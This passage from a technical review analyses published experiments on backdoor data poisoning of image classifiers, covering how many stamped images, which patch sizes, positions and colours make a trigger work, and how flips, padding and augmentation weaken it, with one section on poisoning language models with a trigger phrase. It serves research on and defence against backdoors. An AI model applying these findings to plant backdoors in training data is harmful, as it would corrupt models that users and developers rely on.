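| Yang and colleagues | 20,000 (TinyImageNet, 40 classes) | 5×5 | 200 | 1% | 95.7% | Dirty |
| Yang and colleagues | 20,000 (TinyImageNet, 40 classes) | Four pixels | 1,000 | 5% | 89.1% | Dirty |
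| Carlini and Terzis | 3,000,000 (Conceptual Captions) | 16×16 on 224×224 | 300 | 0.01% | about 50% | False captions |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | 20,000 (CIFAR-10) | 3×3 | 200 | 1% | 4% of trials | Clean |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | 50,000 (CIFAR-10) | 3×3 | 500 | 1% | 92% of trials | Clean |

Among attacks that reached at least 50% success, the poison rate varied by a factor of 500, from 0.01% to 5%, while the number of poisoned images varied by a factor of about 33, from 30 to 1,000. The number may be the steadier measure, but the experiments also differed in network, patch, number of classes and labels. With a solid patch, TinyImageNet needed four times as many poisoned images as CIFAR-10, although it was the smaller dataset. Chen and colleagues' 57 face images from 2017 and Turner and colleagues' 75 CIFAR-10 images fall within the same range of 30 to 1,000. Training settings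 alone can change the minimum amount of poison needed.

### A fixed number of images in a growing dataset

Adding clean images while keeping the number of poisoned ones fixed separates the effect of the share from that of the number. Carlini and Terzis did this by training on subsets of Conceptual Captions, from 50,000 images up to the full 3 million. Computing an ASR for every setting would have required training too many models, so they used a "backdoor z-score" instead. It measures, in standard deviations, how much more similar the model's vectors are for two stamped images than for two unstamped ones. In a model poisoned at 0.01%, the average similarity was 0.78 for stamped pairs and about 0.1 for unstamped pairs, a z-score of about five.

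With 300 stamped images, the score stayed about the same at every dataset size, even though the poison rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 stamped images, the score stayed steady up to a million images but dropped at two and three million, reaching about 2.5 at three million. Carlini and Terzis infer that there is a threshold number of stamped images above which adding more clean data makes no difference.

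The drop with 75 images complicates this. If 75 are enough among one million images but not among three million, the threshold rises with the size of the dataset, if only slowly. The flat result for 300 may mean only that 300 was above the threshold at every size they tried. They trained for 30 epochs in every run, so each stamped image always appeared 30 times, but the stamped images were spread more thinly in larger datasets. With 300 stamped images and batches of 1,024, a batch contained about six stamped images on average in the smallest dataset, while only about one batch in ten contained any in the largest.

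A steady score also doesn't guarantee a steady ASR. Carlini and Terzis show that images with more similar vectors are much more likely to be assigned the same class, but stamped images can have similar vectors without being assigned the target class. On the set of 3 million images, the score was about five but the ASR was only about 50%. They report no ASR for the smaller sets.

Another of their experiments, which used no patch, was less favorable to the attacker. They tried to get one chosen photograph misclassified by adding copies of it with false captions to the training data. Three copies among 3 million images worked in 40% of the models. On a different dataset of 15 million images, 15 copies, the same rate, worked in 20%. If only the number of copies mattered, 15 should have worked at least as often as three. The difference could be due to chance, since there were 32 models per setting,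 or to the datasets' different contents. Still, the result does not support the idea that the same number of poisoned images works equally well whatever the size of the dataset.

The number of stamped images needed also depends on where the patch goes. With 75 stamped images in the full dataset, a patch always placed in the corner gave the score of 2.5, while one placed at random positions gave nearly zero. Above about 300 images, random positions produced the stronger backdoor. This may partly explain why Hayase and Oh's randomly placed patch reached only 73.4% with 100 images, while Yang and colleagues' static patch reached 99.9% with 50.

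Patch size and network size also mattered. With 75 poisoned images, a 2×2 patch didn't work, a 4×4 patch began to work, and patches larger than 16×16 brought no significant gain. Carlini and Terzis never planted the backdoor successfully in a network with 1 million parameters. One with 5 million sometimes scored 5.4 and sometimes 0.3, while networks with 30 million always scored between 5.1 and 5.9.

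### Why the result for language models doesn't carry over

The best-known evidence that a backdoor needs a roughly constant number of poisoned examples comes from text models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Their poisoned documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the backdoor worked if the model wrote gibberish after seeing the phrase. 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, a more than 20-fold difference.

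Most of that range comes from making the model and the dataset larger together. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution by clean text. They varied the amount of text for a model of fixed size, but only from half to double the standard amount, and only for the two smaller models. An image classifier doesn't necessarily grow with its dataset. In Carlini and Terzis's test, the network stayed the same while the data grew 60-fold, and 75 poisoned images were no longer enough.

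Souly and colleagues also found limits to the rule within language models. When they packed many poisoned examples into each training batch, the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor, possibly because learning it takes a certain number of separate updates. In another experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. If image models behave similarly, the number of stamped images needed would also depend on how they are spaced and how much clean training follows the last one.

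The number 250 applies to one phrase, one behavior and one way of training, so it has no special meaning for patches. On CIFAR-10 alone, Yang and colleagues needed 50 poisoned images for a solid patch and 2,500 for a patch of the same size at an opacity of 0.2.

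## The grid of 11,120 models: patch size, position, color and poison rate

Most of the experiments so far either varied one property of the patch or changed several at once, so they can't show how the effects of size, position, color and poison rate combine. In 2023, Abad and colleagues trained models for every combination of three patch sizes (4, 6 and 8% of the image's width), five positions (the four corners and the middle), three colors (black, white and a shade of green) and four poison rates (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2% of the whole training set). They did this on three datasets with four networks, and trained five models for each combination.

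That makes 10,800 models. Another 320 had fainter triggers that cover the whole image, bringing the total to the 11,120 that Abad and colleagues report. The real number may be 1,200 lower, because they also say they tested green only on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, not on the grayscale digits of MNIST.

All the patches were solid squares, and all the attacks were dirty-label. The networks were VGG-19, GoogLeNet, ResNet-152 and the older, shallower AlexNet, all already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. In the first three, Abad and colleagues froze most of the parameters at their existing values and trained only the last layer and the batch-normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing between other layers. They had to unfreeze more of AlexNet before the attack worked at all. Reusing a trained network like this is called transfer learning, and it is common because it takes less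 data and computing power than training from scratch.

### The patches in pixels

The pretrained networks need larger images than those in MNIST or CIFAR-10, so Abad and colleagues enlarged the images in all three datasets. The table gives each patch's width in pixels of the enlarged image, with the width in original pixels in brackets. The counts assume the usual training sets of 60,000, 50,000 and 100,000 images.

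| Dataset | Image width, original and enlarged | 4% patch | 6% patch | 8% patch | Poison count at 0.5% | Poison count at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 → 64 | 2.6 (1.1) | 3.8 (1.7) | 5.1 (2.2) | 300 | 1,200 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 → 128 | 5.1 (1.3) | 7.7 (1.9) | 10.2 (2.6) | 250 | 1,000 |
| TinyImageNet | 64 → 224 | 9.0 (2.6) | 13.4 (3.8) | 17.9 (5.1) | 500 | 2,000 |

None of these widths is a whole number. Abad and colleagues don't state how they rounded them, or whether they stamped the patches before or after enlarging the images. If they stamped the original images and rounded down, the 4% and 6% patches on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were both a single pixel, while the 8% patch was a 2×2 square. Going from 6% to 8% would then have quadrupled the patch's area instead of multiplying it by 1.8.

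### Patch size

Increasing the patch size from 6 to 8% made the biggest difference in the grid. On CIFAR-10, with a black patch at the bottom right and a poison rate of 1%, it raised ResNet's ASR from about 40% to over 90%. A larger black patch at the top right raised GoogLeNet's ASR from around 10% to over 80%. On MNIST, with a white patch at the bottom left, AlexNet's ASR stayed at around 10% with the two smaller patches and reached as much as 80% with the largest.

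An earlier master's thesis from Delft, *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks* (Koffas, 2021), found that increasing patch size also helps when the patches are much larger and far fewer images are stamped. Koffas trained three networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 with at most 100 stamped images, or 0.2% of the training set. The patches were squares of randomly colored pixels, from 8×8 to 17×17 (25 to 53% of the image's width). With ten stamped images and the patch in the middle, one network's ASR after 30 epochs was 26.5% for the 8×8 patch, 60.3% for 11×11, 81.0% for 14×14 and 89.9% for 17×17. With 50 or more stamped images, the attack worked well at every size, so a larger patch could improve it only slightly.

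The thesis also shows that a trigger's shape matters, not only its area. Koffas compared the 8×8 squares with strips of the same area, 2 pixels high and as wide as the image. Averaged over different poison counts and training lengths, the strips had an ASR of 70 to 76%, depending on their position, and the squares 61 to 64%. Both triggers consisted of 64 random pixels, so their trigger strength should have been about the same. Koffas suggests that a long strip affects more of the network's first layer, and counts 136 places where a 3×3 filter touches the strip and 100 where it touches the square. The strips' advantage shrank for larger triggers, as expected under this explanation, because the relative difference in the number of places also shrinks.

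### Position

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Abad and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the corners for 4% and 6% patches, but patches in the middle were less effective. Their ASR was around 10% for every network except AlexNet, about the same as without a backdoor. The 8% patch worked as well in the middle as in the corners.

All these patches were static triggers, so the results show where a backdoor is easy to plant. They don't show what happens when the patch moves after training. When Li and colleagues tested that, shifting the patch by two or three pixels reduced the ASR from 100% to below 50%.

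Although a convolutional filter responds to a pattern wherever it appears in the image, the patch's position affected how well the backdoor worked. Abad and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks sometimes use the absolute position of a feature. They may be right, but the differences could also come from what the patch covers. A patch in the middle usually lies on an object, while one in the corner lies on background, and this alone could make one easier to detect than the other.

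In the Delft thesis, the middle was the worst position in some cases and the best in others. In one of the three networks, the 8×8 square had an average ASR of 61.2% in the middle, 64.4% at the lower right and 64.0% at the upper left. The 17×17 square did best in the middle, with 94.7% against about 87% in the two corners. In ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-152, square patches always did slightly better in the middle.

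Koffas suggests that networks learn strip triggers more easily in the middle because most of the features in CIFAR-10 images are there. Abad and colleagues use almost the same fact to explain the opposite result on MNIST, where a small patch in the middle overlaps the digit. Both effects are possible at different patch sizes. A patch of two or three pixels can be hard to distinguish from the details of the object, but a 17×17 patch covers 28% of the image, including much of what the network would use to identify the correct class.

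In a later multi-domain study from the same group, *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains*, Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) found little effect of position. They placed patches of 4×4, 8×8 and 12×12 pixels at the middle of each edge of images from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing. With 300 or more dirty-label images, the ASR was 100% at every position. With 25 images, the ASR varied by position on Fashion-MNIST, where a patch at the middle of the left edge reached a high ASR even at 4×4 pixels. The study didn't include the corners or the center, so its results can't be used to check the pattern in the grid.

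### Why the corners failed on TinyImageNet

On TinyImageNet, the patch worked well only in the middle. In the corners, the ASR was usually around 0% and reached at most about 40%, with a green patch of 8%. Abad and colleagues suggest that this is because the objects in TinyImageNet are generally not centered, unlike those in MNIST and CIFAR-10.

This could explain a moderate difference. If objects often extend into the corners, a patch there has more to compete with, as it does in the middle of a CIFAR-10 image. But that seems unlikely to make a solid square in a fixed place almost impossible to learn from up to 2,000 examples. It also conflicts with the results of Yang and colleagues, whose 5×5 patches worked on part of TinyImageNet with only 200 stamped images. Five pixels are 7.8% of the original image's width, so these patches were about as large as the largest in the grid, and most of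 their random positions would have been well away from the middle.

Preprocessing may be a simpler explanation. Photographs for ImageNet networks are usually enlarged to 256 pixels and cropped to the central 224, which removes 16 pixels, or 6.25% of the width, from each side. If the patches were stamped before this step, those of 4 and 6% in the corners would have disappeared, and about 4 pixels of the 8% patch's width would have remained. The corner results look much like that, with almost no success except for some of the largest patches. MNIST and CIFAR-10, which Abad and colleagues enlarged to other sizes, would not have been affected. However, they mention only resizing the images to 224×224, not cropping them, so this is a guess that could be checked against their preprocessing code.

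Enlarging the images may also have weakened corner patches, even without cropping. ResNet-152 reduces an image to a coarse grid of cells and averages them before the last layer. The grid is 2×2 for a 64-pixel image, 4×4 for 128 pixels and 7×7 for 224 pixels. A patch in the corner of a TinyImageNet image may affect only a few of the 49 cells, fewer than a patch in the middle would, so averaging dilutes its signal more. With most layers frozen, the network has limited ability to amplify a weak signal. This can't be the whole explanation, because VGG doesn't average its cells at this image size and its corner patches also failed.

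Stamping the patch a little further in from the corner would help tell these explanations apart. If cropping was the cause, the ASR should jump as soon as the whole patch is inside the area that remains after cropping, whereas dilution should make the ASR rise gradually as the patch moves toward the middle.

### Color and contrast with the background

On MNIST, black patches in the corners had a low ASR, but white ones worked. Abad and colleagues attribute this to contrast, since the digits are white on a black background. In a completely black corner, a black patch changes nothing, so the attack only labels 300 to 1,200 unchanged digits as the target class. No network could learn a backdoor from that at any patch size or poison rate. A white patch in the same corner changes every pixel it covers by 255, the largest change possible.

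In the middle of the digit images, neither color worked until the patch reached 8%. A patch's contrast there depends on the digit, since a small white patch disappears on a pen stroke and a small black one disappears in the hole of a 0. The 4% patch was less than 3 pixels wide on the enlarged images, narrower than a typical stroke, so on many digits it would have been invisible or looked like part of the writing.

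Contrast doesn't explain the results on color photographs. The green, which Abad and colleagues drew at random, has red, green and blue values of 102, 179 and 92. On a medium gray background, with 128 in every channel, it changes each pixel by

$$\sqrt{(102-128)^2+(179-128)^2+(92-128)^2}\approx 68$$

while a white or black patch changes it by about 220. Going by trigger strength, green should have been the weakest of the three colors on a typical photograph, by a factor of about three. Yet on TinyImageNet it was the most effective color in the middle and the only one that achieved anything in the corners. For patches smaller than 8% in the middle of CIFAR-10 images, black and white failed on all networks but AlexNet, and only green appears to have worked.

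One possible reason is that an even square of one particular green is rarer in photographs. Many photographs contain black and white areas, such as shadows, bright skies and plain backgrounds, so a small black or white square gives the network little information. Networks trained on ImageNet also already have filters that respond to color. The grid can't confirm this explanation, because it included only one color besides black and white. A test would need several colors with the same contrast, some common in the training photographs and some rare.

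White sometimes had a large advantage over black. With a 4% patch and a 0.5% poison rate, GoogLeNet's ASR on CIFAR-10 was about 10% for a black patch at the top right and almost 90% for a white one at the bottom left. This comparison changes the position as well as the color, but Abad and colleagues report the same tendency with both patches at the top right. The two colors have almost equal contrast on a medium gray background, so this difference also needs another explanation. Abad and colleagues conclude that the best color depends on the dataset and the network, and that no color or position is best everywhere.

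### Does size matter more than the poison rate?

The ASR generally rose with the poison rate. With a black patch at the bottom right, VGG had a higher ASR than the other networks at 0.5%, and ResNet and GoogLeNet reached similar ASRs as the rate increased. Abad and colleagues tested two whole-image triggers on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and the rate had a large effect on both. SSBA adds a faint pattern that differs from image to image, and WaNet slightly warps the image. As the rate increased from 0.5% to 2%, the highest ASR rose from 50% to 90% for SSBA and from 12% to 59% for WaNet. The highest ASR for patches was 99%.

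Even so, Abad and colleagues conclude that patch size contributes more to the ASR than poison rate does. For example, when a black patch in the middle of TinyImageNet pictures was 4% wide, a higher poison rate improved the attack, but when the patch was large, the rate made little difference. With a white patch in the middle, they found that a higher rate could improve the attack drastically at 4% but was nearly irrelevant for large patches.

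These examples show that the two factors interact, but not that one is more important. If a large patch already has an ASR close to 100%, extra poisoned images can't raise it much. For the small patches, they report that the rate mattered a great deal. A complete grid would also let them calculate how much of the variation in ASR each factor explains, which would be better evidence than selected cases.

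The ranking also depends on the ranges tested. The patch's area and the number of poisoned images both grew by a factor of four across the grid. Many attacks failed at the smallest size, but even the lowest rate on CIFAR-10 meant 250 poisoned images, over three times the 75 that Turner and colleagues needed with a 3×3 patch. The experiment therefore covered sizes where attack success rises steeply and, at least for the larger patches, rates where it has already levelled off.

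Koffas and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in the same year, although all five also worked on the grid. They call the poison rate the most influential characteristic in all the applications they tested, which included text, sound and graphs as well as images.

| | Abad and colleagues | Koffas and colleagues, images only |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | MNIST, CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST |
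| Patch width on CIFAR-10 | 4 to 8% of the image | 12.5 to 37.5% of the image |
| Growth in patch area | 4-fold | 9-fold |
| Poison count on CIFAR-10 | 250 to 1,000 | 25 to 850 |
| Growth in poison count | 4-fold | 34-fold |
| More influential factor | Size | Poison rate |

Their smallest patch was wider than the largest one in the grid, and their poison count varied far more, so it isn't surprising that the count seemed more important. For the dirty-label attack, most of the count's effect must have come from increasing it from 25 to 300 images, because the ASR was already 100% at 300.

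The two studies agree more on how patch size and poison rate interact. In Koffas and colleagues' clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, each increase in poisoned images clearly helped the 4×4 patch, but going from 575 to 850 brought no noticeable gain for the 12×12 patch. A larger patch can partly replace extra poisoned images, and researchers have since tried to calculate this trade-off theoretically. The substitution has limits, since the clean-label attack on Fashion-MNIST remained weak even with a 12×12 patch, which is 43% of the image's width.

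### The cost in clean accuracy

The table shows the clean accuracy, in percent, that Abad and colleagues measured at each poison rate. The figures for poisoned models are averages over all patch sizes, positions and colors, including those for which the backdoor failed.

| Dataset | Network | No poison | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 2% | Change from 0 to 2%, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AlexNet | 98.50 | 98.41 | 98.37 | 98.30 | 98.31 | −0.19 |
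| MNIST | GoogLeNet | 98.75 | 98.67 | 98.64 | 98.62 | 98.58 | −0.17 |
| MNIST | ResNet | 98.83 | 98.64 | 98.50 | 98.33 | 98.19 | −0.64 |
| MNIST | VGG | 99.09 | 99.22 | 99.34 | 99.31 | 99.30 | +0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 85.17 | 84.89 | 84.68 | 84.52 | 84.40 | −0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | GoogLeNet | 92.54 | 92.38 | 92.33 | 92.22 | 92.18 | −0.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 96.88 | 96.68 | 96.61 | 96.58 | 96.56 | −0.32 |
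| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.02 | 92.87 | 92.90 | 92.85 | 92.77 | −0.25 |
| TinyImageNet | AlexNet | 21.73 | 21.60 | 21.49 | 21.17 | 20.89 | −0.84 |
| TinyImageNet | GoogLeNet | 70.07 | 70.02 | 69.96 | 69.86 | 69.79 | −0.28 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet | 83.96 | 82.90 | 82.45 | 82.09 | 81.90 | −2.06 |
| TinyImageNet | VGG | 72.66 | 72.60 | 72.51 | 72.41 | 72.33 | −0.33 |

In 11 of the 12 cases, accuracy at a 2% poison rate was lower than without poison, but usually by less than one percentage point. VGG on MNIST improved, but this is probably noise, because the accuracy of the five clean models had a standard deviation of 1.2 points.

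ResNet on TinyImageNet lost the most accuracy, falling from 83.96% to 81.90%. Half of that loss had already occurred at a poison rate of 0.5%. The target class is one of 200 equally sized classes, so misclassifying every image in it would lower accuracy by at most half a percentage point. The poisoned models must therefore also have misclassified more images from other classes.

Failed backdoors may have contributed to this. At a 2% rate, about 2,000 stamped pictures carry the label of the target class, which has only 500 training pictures of its own. If the network can't detect the patch, these are 2,000 mislabeled pictures, and training on them could make it assign ordinary pictures to the target class. The standard deviation between ResNet models also grew from 0.19 points without poison to 0.99 at the 2% rate, which suggests that some patches reduced accuracy more than others. But corner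 patches also failed on the other networks, which lost much less accuracy, so something specific to ResNet must also have contributed.

Abad and colleagues suspect that the loss is greater for large datasets and strong models. Apart from this one case, their table barely supports this. GoogLeNet lost slightly less on TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-10. AlexNet, the weakest network on CIFAR-10, lost more than twice as much there as ResNet, the strongest.

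Koffas and colleagues found that poisoning barely reduced accuracy in their smaller networks. ResNet-9's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.99% without poison and 89.74% with 850 dirty-label images, a difference smaller than the standard deviation between models.

### AlexNet and the frozen layers

AlexNet was the hardest network to backdoor. Abad and colleagues report an ASR of nearly 0% when they trained only its last layer, though this is probably loose wording, as the floor for their measure is about 10% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They then unfroze the network gradually, starting from the output, and found that the backdoor began to work once enough of the network was trainable. Even in the version they used for the grid, the ASR was mostly low, except for patches in the middle of CIFAR-10 images and some of the 8% patches.

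They give two inconsistent accounts of how much of AlexNet they unfroze for the grid. In one, they retrained the three fully connected layers at the end, which combine the features into a decision, and kept the convolutional layers frozen. In the other, they also unfroze some of the convolutional layers. The second account fits the measurements better. With the convolutional layers frozen, AlexNet had a clean accuracy of about 46% on TinyImageNet, but the clean AlexNet models in the grid reached only 21.73%. In the step-by-step test, the ASR jumped after they unfroze the network back to its seventh group of parameters. Counting from the input, that group belongs to a convolutional layer in the usual version of AlexNet.

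Making AlexNet easier to backdoor more than halved its accuracy on TinyImageNet. A user would be unlikely to choose that setup, so AlexNet's results in the grid are hard to apply elsewhere.

Abad and colleagues offer two possible reasons for AlexNet's resistance. It has less capacity than VGG, and its dropout layers, which switch off random neurons during training, are in different places, though they are not sure about the second reason. The freezing itself could also be responsible. AlexNet has no batch-normalization layers, so when only its last layer could change, everything before it was fixed. VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet could still adjust the strength of their features at many points through their batch-normalization layers. Freezing those layers too would show whether the three networks then resist the attack as AlexNet did.

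Abad and colleagues made heat maps of the image regions that most influenced each network's output, using CIFAR-10 models trained with an 8% black patch at the top left and a poison rate of 2%. In the poisoned VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet models, the influential region moved to the patch when the image contained one. In AlexNet, it remained spread over the whole image, which fits that network's low ASR and confirms that it had not learned to rely on the patch. The maps don't explain why.

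Abad and colleagues conclude from the AlexNet tests that backdoors are easier to plant when a model trains from scratch. None of the models in the grid were trained from scratch, and even a fully unfrozen AlexNet starts from its ImageNet parameters. However, Hayase and Oh's single-image attack failed on a pretrained network, which is consistent with the conclusion.

Yang and colleagues' faint one-pixel trigger worked on CIFAR-10 with 250 poisoned images, the same number as at the lowest rate in the grid. One pixel is only 3% of the image's width, less than the smallest patch that Abad and colleagues tested. In the grid, solid black and white patches of 4 and 6% mostly failed in the middle of CIFAR-10 images, even with up to 1,000 stamped images. An 8% patch was therefore probably needed because the networks were mostly frozen and were fed enlarged images, rather than because patch backdoors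 in general have to be that large.

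## What happens when the patch is shifted, flipped or photographed

Outside an experiment, a patch may not appear where it did in training. A user may crop, flip or resize images before classifying them, and a patch on a real object appears in a different part of each photograph. In 2020, Li and colleagues measured how much changing the patch's position matters. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021), a short workshop paper, repeats the main results.

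The experiment used two convolutional networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, trained on CIFAR-10 with a solid 3×3 patch in the bottom right corner. The poison rate was 25% of the whole training set, or 12,500 dirty-label images.

### Moving the patch by a few pixels

In the first test, Li and colleagues moved a black-and-gray patch within the test images without changing its appearance. A shift of two or three pixels, less than 10% of the image's width, lowered the ASR from 100% to below 50%. The patch is three pixels wide, so a sideways shift of two pixels leaves only one column overlapping its original position, and a shift of three leaves none.

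Yang and colleagues needed only 50 poisoned images for a 3×3 patch on CIFAR-10, and Li and colleagues used 12,500, so a shortage of poisoned images can't explain why the backdoor works less well when the patch is moved. But all of these images had the patch on the same nine pixels, which let the network lower its training loss without learning to recognize the patch anywhere else.

The drop fits Abad and colleagues' conclusion from their grid that convolutional networks sometimes use a pattern's absolute position. This could happen in at least two ways. Convolutional layers usually add a border of zeros around the image, so a filter over the corner covers part of that border along with the patch, but a few pixels further in, it covers the patch and some of the picture. The clean images may also contribute, because many have small dark or gray areas away from the corner, and a network that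 reacted to such areas everywhere would make mistakes in training. Li and colleagues did not test either explanation.

### Flips and random padding

A user who doesn't know where the patch is can still move it by transforming the whole image. Li and colleagues tested two transformations, each applied before classification. One flips the image left to right. The other, ShrinkPad, shrinks the 32×32 image by two or four pixels in each dimension, places it at a random position in a 32×32 frame and fills the gap with black pixels. The patch in these tests was black and white, and the other settings stayed the same.

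| Change to the test image | VGG-19, clean accuracy | VGG-19, ASR | ResNet-34, clean accuracy | ResNet-34, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 100% | 94.1% | 100% |
| Left-right flip | 91.0% | 1.1% | 93.6% | 0.8% |
| Shrink by 2 pixels and pad | – | 22.7% | – | 14.9% |
| Shrink by 4 pixels and pad | 87.6% | 1.6% | 91.4% | 1.5% |

The flip lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points on VGG-19 and 0.5 on ResNet-34. The 4-pixel shrink lowered it by 4.3 and 2.7 points, probably because it makes the object smaller and surrounds it with black.

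After a flip, the backdoor had practically no effect. VGG-19 misclassified 9.0% of flipped clean images. If those errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 1.0% of non-target images would be classified as the target class without any patch. The same estimate for ResNet-34 is 0.7%. The measured ASRs were almost the same, at 1.1% for VGG-19 and 0.8% for ResNet-34. After the 4-pixel shrink, the estimates are 1.4% and 1.0%, again close to the measured 1.6% and 1.5%.

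#### Where the patch ends up

The flip moves the patch 29 pixels, from columns 30 to 32 of the 32-column image to columns 1 to 3. It also mirrors the pattern inside the patch. Since a shift of two or three pixels was enough to halve the ASR, it is not surprising that a 29-pixel move removed the effect.

Padding moves the patch much less, and sometimes not at all. A 30×30 image can sit in a 32×32 frame in nine positions (3 × 3), and only the one at the far right and bottom leaves the patch's outer corner where it was. A 28×28 image has 25 possible positions (5 × 5), and again only one keeps the corner in place. If the patch worked only in that position, the ASR would be about 11% (1 in 9) after the 2-pixel shrink and 4% (1 in 25) after the 4-pixel shrink, plus about one percentage point for ordinary errors.

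After the 2-pixel shrink, the measured ASR was 14.9% for ResNet-34, slightly more than the 11.1% that one position in nine would give, and 22.7% for VGG-19, about two in nine. The patch probably still worked some of the time in the three other positions that move the corner by no more than one pixel in each direction.

After the 4-pixel shrink, the ASR was less than half of the expected 4%. Even if every success on VGG-19 came from the one position that keeps the patch's corner in place, the patch worked there at most 40% of the time. The shrinking itself may explain this, because it reduces the patch from 3 pixels wide to about 2.6 and blends its edges with the surrounding picture. The patch therefore looks different even when its corner hasn't moved.

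These calculations assume that ShrinkPad chooses every position with equal probability, but Li and colleagues describe the padding only as random and "around the shrunk image". If the procedure always left at least one black pixel on every side, a 2-pixel shrink would always move the corner diagonally by one pixel, and a 4-pixel shrink would move it by one to three pixels in each direction. The measured results would also fit that rule, in which case the shift alone, rather than the patch's altered appearance, would have brought the ASR down to the floor.

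#### Evidence from inside the network

Li and colleagues traced which channels contributed most to the prediction for 100 test images, to see how the networks processed a displaced patch. The networks relied on different channels for stamped images than for clean ones. After the 4-pixel shrink, they relied on much the same channels for the stamped images as for clean ones. Heat maps of the most influential pixels highlighted the patch in ordinary stamped images but mainly the object after the shrink. The networks therefore seem to have treated the displaced patch as an unimportant part of the picture, rather than recognizing it and reacting more weakly.

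Other static triggers had the same weakness. For a version of the patch with an opacity of 0.2, a flip lowered the ASR from 100% to 0.9% on VGG-19 and 0.8% on ResNet-34. For a trigger covering the whole image, a noise-like pattern optimized to mislead networks, a flip lowered the ASR from 100% to 3.6% on VGG-19 and 0.7% on ResNet-34. A flip can still disrupt a trigger that fills the image if the pattern is different on the left and the right.

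### A trigger in all four corners

Only the symmetrical trigger from Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack still worked after the images were flipped. It repeats a small pattern in all four corners, with the copies mirrored to make the trigger symmetrical. Li and colleagues used it at an opacity of 0.25 on a quarter of the target class, or 1,250 images.

| Change to the test image | VGG-19, ASR | ResNet-34, ASR |
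|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 98.7% |
| Left-right flip | 95.7% | 98.8% |
| Shrink by 2 pixels and pad | 67.1% | 24.2% |
| Shrink by 4 pixels and pad | 3.7% | 4.8% |

A horizontal flip swaps the left and right copies of the patch in the four corners. These copies are mirror images of each other, so the trigger looks the same afterward. The picture behind it changes, but the network learned to respond to the trigger over many different pictures.

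Shrinking the image by 4 pixels brings the left and right copies of the patch four pixels closer together than in training, and does the same to the top and bottom copies. Wherever the shrunken image lands in the frame, at most one copy can be in its original corner. If all positions are equally likely, this happens in 4 of 25 cases, or 16% of the time. The ASR on VGG-19 was only 3.7%, so one slightly shrunken copy in its original corner was usually not enough to trigger the backdoor.

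The 2-pixel shrink did less damage on VGG-19, where the ASR was three times as high as with the single patch. The geometry is more favorable here because in each of the nine positions at least one copy is within one pixel of its original place in both directions. ResNet-34 benefited less, and its ASR fell to 24.2%, which suggests it had learned the exact positions more strictly.

### Stamping before or after augmentation

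Li and colleagues kept the patch unusually steady during training. They used a common form of data augmentation that pads each training image by four pixels on every side and cuts out a random 32×32 window, which shifts the picture by up to four pixels in each direction. They stamped the patch after this step, so it always covered the same nine pixels while the picture behind it moved.

An attacker who runs the whole training process can stamp the patch after augmentation, so that it stays in place. Someone who only contributes images to a dataset has to stamp them first, and the victim's augmentation then moves the patch along with the picture. The sensitivity to small shifts was therefore seen in models that never trained on a moved patch, and a backdoor planted through a poisoned dataset may not be as sensitive.

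The same crops would have had a large effect if they had come after the stamping. There are 9 × 9 = 81 possible windows, and only one leaves the patch where it was. Another 24 shift the patch but keep all of it, 24 cut off part of it, and 32 remove it completely. Random flips would also put the patch on the left side half the time.

Cropping the training images puts the patch in many different places, so the backdoor should be less sensitive to position at test time. But the patch is missing from about 40% of the crops of poisoned images and incomplete in another 30%, so the attack may need more poisoned images to work at all.

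#### Measurements with the victim's augmentation

In 2019, Turner and colleagues stamped triggers on CIFAR-10 images of frogs for their clean-label attack, then trained with and without augmentation by random flips and random crops of two pixels. A patch in one corner worked about as well as the four-corner trigger without augmentation, but was "essentially ineffective" with it.

The patch didn't have to disappear for this to happen. If cropping shifts the picture by at most two pixels in each direction, some of a 3×3 patch always remains, and all of it remains in 9 of the 25 possible crops. A clean-label attack may be especially vulnerable because the network can use the frog's features instead when the patch becomes less reliable, even though Turner and colleagues had made the frog harder to recognize.

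By contrast, augmentation raised the success rate of the four-corner trigger. Flips leave this trigger unchanged, and at least one complete copy remains after any small crop. Turner and colleagues suggest that augmentation makes the classification task harder, so the network relies more on the trigger. The difference can't be due mainly to the four copies covering four times the area of one, because the two triggers performed about equally without augmentation.

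This comparison covers one target class and one kind of attack. Turner and colleagues don't report it for dirty-label poisoning, which pushes the network more strongly to learn the patch, even if the patch is sometimes incomplete.

A later paper, *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022), supports the finding about fixed patches. It reports that training with random rotations, resized crops and flips damaged backdoors with a fixed trigger. The same training did less against triggers that cover the whole image, and it strengthened some of them. In tests by Li and colleagues, a flip at test time defeated a whole-image trigger. The two results are compatible because a network trained on flipped copies of a whole-image pattern can learn both versions, whereas Li and colleagues' network had learned only one.

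Some kinds of augmentation weaken a backdoor without moving the patch. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) tested a 4×4-pixel patch on CIFAR-10 images of one class. Training with CutMix, which replaces a rectangle in one image with the same area of another and mixes their labels in proportion, lowered the ASR from 100% to 36%. Mixup, which blends two whole images, did not help.

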